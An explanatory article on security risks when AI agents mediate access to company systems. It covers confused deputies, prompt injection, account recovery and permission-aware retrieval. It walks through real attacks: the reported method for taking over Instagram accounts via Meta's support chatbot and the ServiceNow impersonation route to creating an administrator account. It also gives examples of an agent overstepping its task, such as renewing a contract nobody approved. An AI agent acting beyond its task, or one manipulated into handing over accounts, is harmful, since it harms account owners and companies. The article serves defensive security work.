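# Security risks when language-model agents mediate access to company systems

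## How companies control access, and what an agent in the middle changes

Companies keep payroll files, customer records and internal mail on computer systems, and limit which people and programs may open each. Engineers call this access control. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users first had to share one machine.

Companies have begun to place language-model agents between their staff and these systems. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as a database query or a password reset, to carry out a task. An employee who used to open a payroll page or ring the help desk can now ask an agent to open the record or reset the password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review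 of research up to mid-2026, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools can change data or settings as well as read them.

Security is difficult because the agent has access that the person typing may lack. An outsider can try to manipulate the agent, an employee can ask it for something they have no right to see, and the agent can take an action nobody requested.

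### One request in an ordinary application

Ines plans shifts at Brennick, a fictional warehouse company, and wants to see what she earned in September. She opens the payroll page and enters her password and a code from her phone. This step, called authentication, establishes who or what is making a request. When she clicks on her record, her browser sends the payroll application a message that amounts to "Ines, read, record 4471". The application checks the message against Brennick's rules, which let employees read their own records and payroll staff read any record. This step, called authorization, determines whether the requester may do what they asked to do. Record 4471 belongs to Ines, so the application fetches it.

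Surapani and colleagues separate authentication from authorization because the two steps fail differently. A thief with Ines's password and phone can log in as her, and the authorization rules, though working correctly, then give the thief her access. If the developers forgot the authorization step, Ines could change 4471 to 4472 in the address bar and read the pay of Tomas, who works in payroll. Stronger authentication would not prevent this, because she is logged in as herself.

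The principles behind a sound authorization step go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. They pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. Their principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." At Brennick, the application therefore has to run its rule when Ines asks for 4471 and again when she asks for 4472. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this principle that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that engineers should distrust any shortcut that remembers an earlier approval. If Tomas moves from payroll to sales at noon, an approval stored that morning would keep everyone's pay open to him all afternoon.

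A companion principle, least privilege, means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Ines gets one record, and the payroll application gets the pay table but no power over passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the main benefit as limiting the damage an accident or error can do. They also wanted every system to refuse access by default, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out somebody who then complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people lets somebody in, and nobody may ever find out.

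The payroll application can read every pay record because it serves the whole company. Ines's access is limited only because a programmer placed a check between her click and the database.

### The confused deputy

A program with wide authority that acts for people with narrow authority is a kind of deputy, and it can go wrong without any break-in. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the standard example, which took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file where it would write debugging notes.

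Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging notes. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

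Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and had no way to state which it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy does not say that the customer meant harm, and the problem can occur without harmful intent.

He also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to write there. It could reject SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could reject the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. Tymshare then added a command that let a program switch between its own authority and the customer's,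 but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

Hardy preferred capabilities, a design in which a customer hands over an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and permits its use. A customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot name it as a destination. The design is useful because customers can choose only files they have permission to use. In Tymshare's system, the customer chose the file, but the compiler wrote to it using its own permissions.

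### How an agent works

The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Engineers usually call that software the harness. The model only produces text. The harness sends the model its input, reads the output, runs the tools and can normally use the passwords or keys that the tools require.

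The parts work in a loop. The harness first assembles a text from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model continues the text. Its continuation may be a reply to the user, or it may be a tool call, which is a structured line with the name of a tool and the values to give it. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of it as

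$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here *a* is the action at step *t*, *f* is the model and *p* is the user's request. *Tr* is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and *M* is memory kept between sessions, including the standing instructions. The sign ~ means that the harness draws the action at random from the possible ones according to their probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions.

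Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as a single stream of text. Older software can keep commands and data apart. When a web form passes a customer's name to a database by the recommended method, the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer types. A language model has no such separation, as David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give priority to instructions. This makes mistakes less likely, but it does not create a boundary that the software enforces. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a document or email that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

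David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy once someone finds the fault, but he expects the risk in a model to remain, and he advises companies to limit what a confused model can do. His argument rests on how models work rather than on how often they fail. A better model may make fewer mistakes and still lack a boundary between instructions and data.

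### The same request through a staff assistant

Suppose Brennick now gives its employees a staff assistant, an agent in a chat window with tools to search the company's documents, read HR records, reset passwords and send e-mail. The HR records include pay. Because the assistant serves everyone, including payroll, the engineers set up one service account for it, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. That account can read every HR record, reset any employee's password, search every shared folder and e-mail any address. The assistant's standing instructions include a sentence telling it to show employees only their own records.

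Ines signs in and asks what she earned in September. The harness adds her question and a line that identifies her to the model's input. The model produces a call to the HR tool with the number 4471. The harness runs the call under the service account. The HR system checks that account, finds that it may read any record, and returns the file. The model then writes a sentence with the figure, and Ines gets her answer faster than she would have from the payroll page.

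On another day Ines asks what Tomas earns. If the model produces a call with 4472, the HR system runs the same check on the same account and returns his file. Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy for agents with almost this case, in which a signed-in user who has no permission to open the HR database asks for all employees' salaries, and the agent, which does have permission, runs the query. Brennick's HR system has checked every access, as complete mediation seems to demand, but it has checked the assistant each time and never Ines. It therefore lacks the foolproof identification of each request's source that Saltzer and Schroeder required.

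The sentence in the standing instructions may well lead the model to refuse. But the model predicts that refusal from the text it is given, and Ines supplies part of that text. She might write that she is covering for Tomas this week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the weakness to training, since developers generally do not train models to question whether a person has the authority to give an instruction. The HR system cannot solve the problem by inspecting the call, because the call to read record 4472 is the same whether it comes from a request by Ines or by a payroll officer, who is allowed to see the record. Siu and colleagues' central argument is that whether an action is secure depends on who asked for it and for what purpose.

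Brennick's engineers could add the missing check themselves, in the harness or in front of the HR system, but the software kits that companies build agents with may not include it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three such kits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks each call and its values against a rule about who may do what. In a demonstration with a mock payments system, he gave LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the framework ran it. He wrote the call by hand and tested no live company, so the demonstration doesn't show how often models produce such calls, but it does show that the values are checked only where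 a developer has added a check.

The payroll page and the assistant can serve the same question from Ines, yet they differ at every point where something could go wrong.

| | Payroll page | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | Ines, through the buttons and fields that the developers built | Ines, in free text, and the author of any document or record that the assistant reads |
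| Whose authority does the work | The application's, after a check of Ines's own rights | The service account's, with a check of Ines's rights only if Brennick adds one |
| What can be done | Display of one record | Any sequence of the four tools, with values that the model picks |
| Where data can leave | Ines's screen | Ines's screen, an e-mail to any address, and the text that goes to the model's provider |
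| Who notices | Whoever reads the HR log, which lists each request under the employee's name | Perhaps nobody, as the HR log lists the service account every time |

The first row shows the biggest difference from Hardy's story. The Tymshare customer could influence only the name of a file, and an engineer could in principle have checked every place in the code where the compiler wrote a file. The assistant's choice of tool and values can depend on any sentence in the stream, including those written by people without an account at Brennick.

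The third row matters because tools can be combined. Reading an HR record is harmless enough when Tomas does it for his work, and so is sending e-mail, but together they make it possible to send the pay table outside the company. Least privilege therefore has to limit access by task as well as by program. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to summarize issues from one engineering project, using a credential that opens many projects. The agent can go beyond its task without malice or disobedience.

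In the last row, the missing name can be recovered if the harness keeps its own log and someone joins the two logs. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, August 2026), a guide for heads of security, lists the minimum such a log should hold, including the person who started the work, the agent and its task, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. David C gives a reason to record failures too, which is that attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

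### When nobody attacks

OpenAI's guide also compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order, notices anything odd, and pays or asks a manager. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and the related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

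The employee, the conventional software and the agent respond differently when the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would stall invoice processing. The employee recognizes that renewing is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The conventional software stops. The agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and try to pay. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, so the payment can pass every check and leave the company with a contract that nobody decided to sign. OpenAI concludes that a valid credential does not give permission for everything it makes possible.

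This case was invented by a company that sells agents, and the employee in it is careful. It illustrates a type of failure but does not show how often it happens. Still, it separates what an account is permitted to do from what a task includes, which conventional software had kept together. Developers of a payment program write its possible actions in advance, so limits on the account and the amount cover most of what can happen. An agent composes its actions as it goes, so the company has to state what the task includes.

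OpenAI offers three measures for judging such a deployment. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have acted. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before a person or another system has to decide. Brennick's assistant scores badly on all three. It can reach every HR record and every password, no control outside the model limits that access, and it can email the entire pay table to a stranger without waiting for anyone. The instruction to show employees only their own records does not reduce the blast radius, because it is guidance to the model and no other component enforces it.

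### Gatekeeper agents and answer engines

Brennick's assistant does two jobs that security people tend to treat separately. When it resets a password, it is a gatekeeper agent, an agent through which people get access to a system or have their access changed. When it searches the shared folders and replies in a paragraph, it is an answer engine, an agent that searches a body of documents and writes one answer instead of listing sources. NIST drew a similar line in its request for information, which covered systems that make lasting changes outside themselves and left out chatbots and document-retrieval systems that do not act on their own.

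An assistant that only answers questions can still cause harm. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, ranks a bad action based on outdated documents at a higher risk level than a bad answer. That ranking seems right for errors of fact, since a person can still doubt an answer before acting on it. It fits disclosure less well. If the assistant tells Ines what Tomas earns, it has changed nothing in any database, but no administrator can undo the disclosure.

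In practice one product often does both jobs, mostly for convenience. The chat window, harness and model are the same for both, and an answer engine becomes a gatekeeper agent when a developer adds one tool to its list. Employees also combine the two in a single message. Someone locked out of the travel system might ask what the rule for lockouts is and also ask the agent to restore their access.

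Combining the two jobs carries a risk that neither has alone, because the documents the model found for its answer are still in its input when it composes the reset. Suppose an old help page at Brennick says that a colleague may request a reset on someone's behalf, a practice the company dropped two years ago. A search page would list that document with its date, and Ines could see that it was out of date. But the assistant can take the rule from the page, tell Ines that it applies, and reset Tomas's password at her request.

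## When the agent decides who gets in

When Ines asked the Brennick assistant to reset Tomas's password, she had signed in, so the company at least knew who was asking. Many reset requests come from people who cannot sign in because they forgot a password or lost a phone. Account recovery lets them back in by accepting other evidence in place of the password, which attracts attackers.

### The steps of account recovery

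Suppose Tomas has lost his phone and forgotten his password. He goes through up to five steps to get back in, and each needs its own check.

| Step | What Tomas does | The check that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of identity | Gives his username | Only that the account exists, since anyone may know a username |
| Proof | Offers evidence, such as a code from a mailbox on file | That the evidence matches something Brennick recorded before the claim |
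| Change of contact address | Asks Brennick to replace the email address on file | Proof that does not depend on the new address, and a warning to the old one |
| Reset link | Asks for a link to set a new password | That the link goes to an address on file, works once and expires soon |
| Login | Enters the new password | A second factor, such as a code from an app or a physical key |

If Tomas can read a code that Brennick emails him, he has shown that he controls that mailbox. This supports his claim to the account only if the address was on file beforehand. Changing the address is therefore the most sensitive step, because Brennick will send every later code and link to the new address.

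A company can't simply ban such changes, since people who have lost their old mailbox need them and must prove who they are another way. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) mentions recognizing a person's usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video. Location is weak evidence because an attacker can fake it with a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere so that a website sees that computer's location.

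An agent can do a good job of asking Tomas what went wrong, explaining his options and taking down an address. But comparing that address with the one on file needs no judgement, and ordinary code will do it the same way every time. Under complete mediation, the check belongs in the component that sends the link, because web forms, clerks and agents all have to go through it.

### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

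In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the worldwide release of an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on requests, including password resets (Meta, 2026). It typically responded in under five seconds. Meta had also begun to offer it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Within weeks, attackers were using Meta's recovery system to take over Instagram accounts. In a filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The weakness may have been known before the breach, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that users of the messaging service Telegram had discussed it since March.

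The public learned of the attack on the last weekend of May. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, instructions circulated on Telegram, and pro-Iranian images appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names, which collectors buy, with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that this method was used (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, 2026), so the best-known hack may not be an example of this attack.

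The hackers released a video that purportedly shows their method. Bruce Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) quotes a press description of it. In the video, the attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account's owner, then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, a password reset button appeared, and the attacker chose a new password. The code proved only that the attacker had access to the new address. If the video is accurate, the only evidence connecting the attacker to the account was their apparent location, which a VPN can fake.

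On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. The repair may still have worked, because owners could have discovered earlier thefts on Tuesday, and some people in those channels were selling stolen accounts and had reason to exaggerate.

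Meta gave the total as 20,225 people in its Maine filing. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta called its figure an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek applied that caveat to the national total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gave the number as "at least 20,225", which presents Meta's upper bound as a minimum. The count also leaves out accounts that had two-factor authentication and received an unwanted reset, so it covers probable takeovers, not every reset that the system should have refused.

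Two-factor authentication kept attackers out of accounts even when they could trigger a reset, as Engadget clarified in a correction on 10 June. The hackers reported the same limit, and Krebs on Security judged that even a code by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked them. The login system requires the second factor after the reset, whatever an attacker types into the support chat. This protection works only if the recovery process cannot switch the second factor off, but a user who has lost his phone, like Tomas, will ask it to do that.

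Meta told Nebraska that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make Instagram check the email address against existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. According to the Maine filing, Meta formally notified users on 19 June, nearly three weeks after it discovered the attacks.

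### A persuaded model or a missing check

Press reports described the takeovers as hackers tricking a chatbot. In the first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the hackers said they asked the bot to change the address on someone else's profile and it did. But Meta told regulators in a letter that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed "a bug in a separate code path", which did not check that the address a person gave matched the one on the account.

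The two accounts differ on whether the model or ordinary code was responsible for checking who owned the account. If the model was supposed to judge this from the chat, then attackers persuaded it, and correcting its response to one wording does not correct its response to others. Schneier takes this view. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic but thinks such tactics "cannot be blocked as a class", and concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. If Meta's account is right, ordinary code was supposed to compare two addresses and failed to, so a web form connected to the same code would have let the same attackers in.

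Both accounts come from interested parties. A company lawyer signed the letter, and Meta has reason to blame a bug rather than the product's design. The video came from hackers who wanted attention, and it shows only the chat window, so viewers can't tell from it which component should have refused. The two accounts are compatible, however. The attacker asked, the assistant passed the address on, and no other component stopped the reset.

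The reported request was simple, which supports Meta's account of the mechanism. The attacker gave a username and a new address and offered to return the code, without inventing an emergency or disguising any instructions. If the model had been told to guard the account, it would probably have refused some such requests, and the hackers would have needed to share a more elaborate script. But the words "functioned as intended" are hardly reassuring, because they imply that Meta meant the assistant to start resets for strangers and relied on a single comparison elsewhere to stop the unauthorized ones.

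The video and Meta's letter also place the failure at different steps. In the video, the assistant adds a new contact address to the account, and the reset follows. In the letter, the system sends a reset link to an address that does not belong to the account. Meta's promised repair, a comparison just before the reset, would reject such an address. It would not help if an attacker could first get the address on file replaced on weak evidence, because the new address would then match. Meta's *Customer support* page lists changing contact information among the assistant's functions, although it does not present this as a service for people who are logged out. Meta therefore needs a check both before changing an address and before sending a reset link.

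Either way, the comparison should run in code that the conversation cannot influence. A commenter on Schneier's post added a second safeguard, keeping the secret part of the reset link away from the model. A confused model could then request a reset but could not send a working link to the wrong address.

Meta had also described a system that might have detected the thefts after they happened. When it announced the assistant, Meta reported that its security AI had prevented an account takeover in an early test by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. An attacker who uses a VPN server near the owner's home can avoid appearing to log in from a new location. Meta did not say in its letter whether the system was monitoring the accounts that attackers took over.

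### Callers and help desks

Attackers deceived help desks long before companies gave the work to AI agents. In September 2023 intruders disrupted the hotels and casinos of MGM Resorts, and press accounts at the time traced the break-in to a caller who posed as an employee to the IT help desk. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as easy to trick as human support staff. The Next Web, by contrast, wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address. It gave no evidence of how reliably human agents do this, and the MGM case is a reason for doubt. Regardless of which is easier to deceive, deceiving an AI agent has different consequences from deceiving a human one.

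A help-desk worker takes one call at a time, and an attacker who wants a hundred accounts needs a hundred conversations. Meta's assistant was available at all hours, in every language that Facebook and Instagram support. Meta's upper bound of 20,225 accounts taken over in the 44 days before it noticed averages about 460 a day. The takeovers were surely not spread evenly, and many may have come in the last few days, but a call centre would struggle to hand over accounts at that rate.

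An agent's uniformity matters as much as its speed, because a check missing from the software is missing for everyone. A trick that deceives one human worker may fail on a colleague who asks the right question. Once a method worked on Instagram, the hackers could share it as a short video, and people with no skill at deception could use it.

A worker with doubts can also put the caller on hold and ask a supervisor. An agent does this only if its developers have set the conditions for handing a case to a person, and those conditions have to cover requests that look routine. In the same announcement, Meta wrote that people would keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. That passage was about content enforcement and did not mention account recovery.

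The lack of human staff also hurt the victims. Users who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to take the problem to a person. Recovery wasn't much better before the assistant. One security blog, quoted by Krebs on Security, estimated that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, which the assistant was presumably meant to fix. Companies under the same pressure to speed up recovery should note that a delay before a new address takes effect makes real owners wait but gives theft victims time to object.

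### An outsider in an administrator's name

The Instagram attackers took over accounts one by one, but a flaw in ServiceNow's software could have let an outsider into a whole company's system. ServiceNow's customers use its chatbot to let employees order hardware, file support tickets and look things up, often from chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that someone with no account could act as any user of a customer's system by knowing that user's email address. ServiceNow confirmed the substance of his finding in its entry in the public register of software flaws, shown in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

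When a message arrives from an outside chat service, ServiceNow has to verify that the service is genuine and then identify the employee who is writing. According to AppOmni, the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents did both badly. A service proved it was genuine with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The software then identified the employee by email address alone, bypassing the company's normal login and its second factor. Anyone who learned the secret could therefore give an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow would treat their messages as the administrator's.

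Costello considered these faults a fairly small risk on their own. To demonstrate what they allowed, he sent a human support worker a message under an administrator's name, asking them to set up an account for a contractor. The worker's reply went to an address that an attacker would not control, so the attempt would have failed if the worker had become suspicious and asked a question.

ServiceNow's AI product came with an example agent that could create records in any table of the database. In AppOmni's demonstration, Costello acted as an administrator and had this agent create a new user and give it administrator rights. Granting those rights requires the new user's identification number, which an attacker could not see because the replies went elsewhere. Costello got around this by putting both actions into one message, so that the agent carried the number from the first to the second.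 He could then reset the new user's password and log in normally.

In this case, code attached the wrong identity to the message before the model received it. The agent then did what an administrator is allowed to request, without anyone having deceived the model. A database rule that lets administrators create users would also have allowed the request, just as Brennick's payroll rules would accept requests from a thief who had logged in as Ines.

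AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts, and it published its advisory in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). AppOmni, which sells protection for this kind of software, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The flaw was certainly serious, but AppOmni's claim is based on what an attacker could have done.

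ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's powers more than the failure to identify the user. Both needed fixing, and ServiceNow also removed the example agent. AppOmni advises customers to require a second factor whenever the software links an outside identity to an account, to approve each agent before it goes live, and to remove unused agents. It recommends removing them because Costello found that any active agent could run through this route if the user named in the request had the necessary permissions. Customers had generally assumed that an agent could run only after they deployed it to a chat channel with the AI features switched on.

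## When the agent answers questions from company data

Most people use Brennick's staff assistant to look up facts, such as how much leave they have left or what a supplier charges. The answer can include information Brennick meant to keep from them, and someone can deliberately make the answer false.

### From a file to an answer

Answer engines usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for text related to the question and the model writes a reply from the results. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes company systems where the search may cover email, a knowledge base and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files.

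Before anyone asks a question, a program called a connector copies the text out of Brennick's shared folders and cuts it into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The connector stores the passages and their embeddings in an index. When Ines asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives perhaps ten of them to the harness. The harness adds them to the language model's input next to her question, and the language model writes the answer.

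A file's original permissions can be lost at each stage. In the shared folder, every file has a list of people who may open it. The connector needs to read every file to copy it, so it runs under an account that can open them all. The copy is stored in a different database, with no access list unless the developers copy that too. The search then ranks passages by how closely they match the question. *Securing the Agent* observes that a confidential passage can be returned simply because it scores highest. Once the passages are in the model's input, they are ordinary text, and the model can use any of them in its reply.

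*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested a search that ignored permissions. Of 100,000 inputs assembled from its results, 82,266 contained at least one item the user had no right to see. The test searched an agent's stored memories rather than company files, and the store included deliberately planted distracting items. The result shows that ranking by relevance gives no protection, but it doesn't show how often a real company's assistant would leak data.

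### Ten passages, seven of them forbidden

Suppose Ines asks the agent whether night shifts at Brennick's northern warehouse will change next year. Of the ten passages closest to her question, three come from a shift calendar and a staff notice, which she may open, and seven come from a reorganization plan that only directors may open. Brennick can apply its access rule in three places.

| Where the rule applies | What enters the model's input | What Ines gets | Main weakness |
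|---|---|---|---|
| In an instruction to the model | All ten passages | An answer that may draw on the plan | Another wording of the question may release the plan |
| In a filter after the search | The three permitted passages | A safe answer, perhaps a thin one | Useful permitted passages in eleventh place or lower never arrive |
| In a filter before the search | Ten permitted passages | The fullest answer she is entitled to | The search needs an accurate list of what she may read |

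A typical instruction to the model is "do not reveal confidential information". *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that this comes too late, because the forbidden text is already in the prompt. In its example, a junior analyst's innocent question retrieves executive pay or merger documents. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, reached the same conclusion in guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They want the company's existing permission system to limit the search and filter the results before anything reaches the model.

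Experiments support them. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained models to answer or refuse according to the user's role. The models rejected clearly unauthorized roles, such as random or external ones, almost every time, but the better methods detected subtler mismatches only about 70% of the time. Ines, a real employee with an ordinary question about her own work, resembles the subtle cases. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4.1, then a strong model, struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer models would probably do better, but the seven forbidden passages would still be in the input, and Ines can rephrase her question as often as she likes. Using a model to filter the passages has a similar weakness. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy with that design on synthetic roles and says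 the system isn't ready for deployment.

Filtering after the search keeps forbidden text away from the model. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission checker, calls this the most common approach. The software retrieves candidate passages, uses the checker to determine which ones the user may view, and passes only those to the model. This works well as long as enough permitted passages remain. If Ines may read three in ten of the passages near her question, the search has to fetch about 33 to find ten she may read, on average. On a sensitive subject, the permitted share may be far lower because the most relevant documents are the restricted ones.

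Filtering before the search avoids that loss by looking only at passages Ines may read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the drawbacks. A separate index for each role makes searching simple, but the company then stores a passage once for every role that shares it. A single index saves space, but much of the search effort goes to passages the user may not read. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) predicts that filtering first will generally find more of the right passages, but that filtering afterwards is better when most items pass the filter. In the memory experiment, filtering before the search and filtering after it found exactly the same permitted evidence, but only because the distracting items never filled the later filter's 20-item window.

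*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) reports that the two filters also differ in security. The paper covers PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, three widely used database and search products that can search all the data and remove the private results afterwards. The hidden records still affect how long a query takes or how the visible results score. An ordinary user could reconstruct hidden records or approximate hidden text by sending many carefully chosen queries. How far this works through an application depends on the queries the application allows. An assistant that accepts a plain question and returns a paragraph gives such a user fewer ways to do this than one that writes and runs any database query on request.

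Where the filter's code runs also matters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the kinds of bugs developers introduce when they write permission filters in application code. Two in every 1,000 queries leaked another team's data, but none did when PostgreSQL applied the permission rule to each row. Because the simulation assumed the bugs, 0.2% isn't an estimate of how often real filters fail, but it illustrates the advantage of enforcing one rule in the database over relying on each programmer to remember a filter. That advantage depends on accurate labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, reports that hybrid graph-based retrieval stayed vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the document labels.

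### Permissions that change after indexing

A copied access list goes out of date in the same way as the stored approval that left pay records open to Tomas after he moved to sales. The shared folder blocks him at once, but if the connector copies the lists only at night, the index will correctly apply the old list and the assistant will keep answering his questions about pay until the next copy.

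*Beyond Similarity Search* measured a related delay, between a change to a document's descriptive data and the matching change to its embedding. The mean was 3.54 milliseconds when the two were stored in separate databases, which is negligible for Tomas. His problem is how often the connector checks the folders, since a nightly schedule leaves a delay of up to a day.

Checking permissions when a question is asked keeps the agent from answering with documents the user is no longer allowed to open. A tutorial from Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings, demonstrates this with a test that any company could copy. A user named Kim has permission to open two documents. The test is to ask a question about one of them, remove Kim's permission to open it, and ask the question again. The search will still find the passage because its embedding hasn't changed, so only a check against current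 permissions can keep it out of the answer.

Checking every passage in a large index this way would be slow. Brennick could use the copied lists to narrow the search and then check the ten remaining passages against the live permissions, which is few enough for one request. The live check catches permissions that people have lost since the last copy. Someone who gained access this morning may get a poorer answer until the next copy, but this doesn't expose any data.

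Text from the index can also be stored elsewhere. The passages Tomas retrieved in the morning may still be in his chat history, and the assistant may have saved a summary in its memory. Access checks on new searches don't cover either, so the harness has to discard or recheck old text when someone's access changes.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, caused the software to skip a rule meant to protect confidential material. Customers can mark an email "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps marked material out of places where the company doesn't want it. One such policy excludes confidential emails and files from Copilot.

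On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing confidential emails despite their labels. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed this in a 3 February advisory to a code issue that let Copilot pick up labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February, and TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February. Public copies of Microsoft's notices did not give the number of customers or emails involved, or the date the fault first appeared.

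Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, since the emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages. TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said that the emails' contents stayed with their authors and that no patient information was exposed. The bug broke the rule about what Copilot may process but not the rule about who may read an email. Companies want the processing rule because a summary is easy to paste into a report or a chat, where the label on the original no longer protects it.

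Office365ITPros also tested the policy after the fix by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the content but replied that it had found an internal reference marked as sensitive. Nothing leaked, because the tester had written the email himself. But if an assistant gave the same reply about a file that the asker may not open, it would confirm that the project exists, which may be most of the secret if the project is a merger or a round of layoffs. An assistant avoids this disclosure if its search never returns the file.

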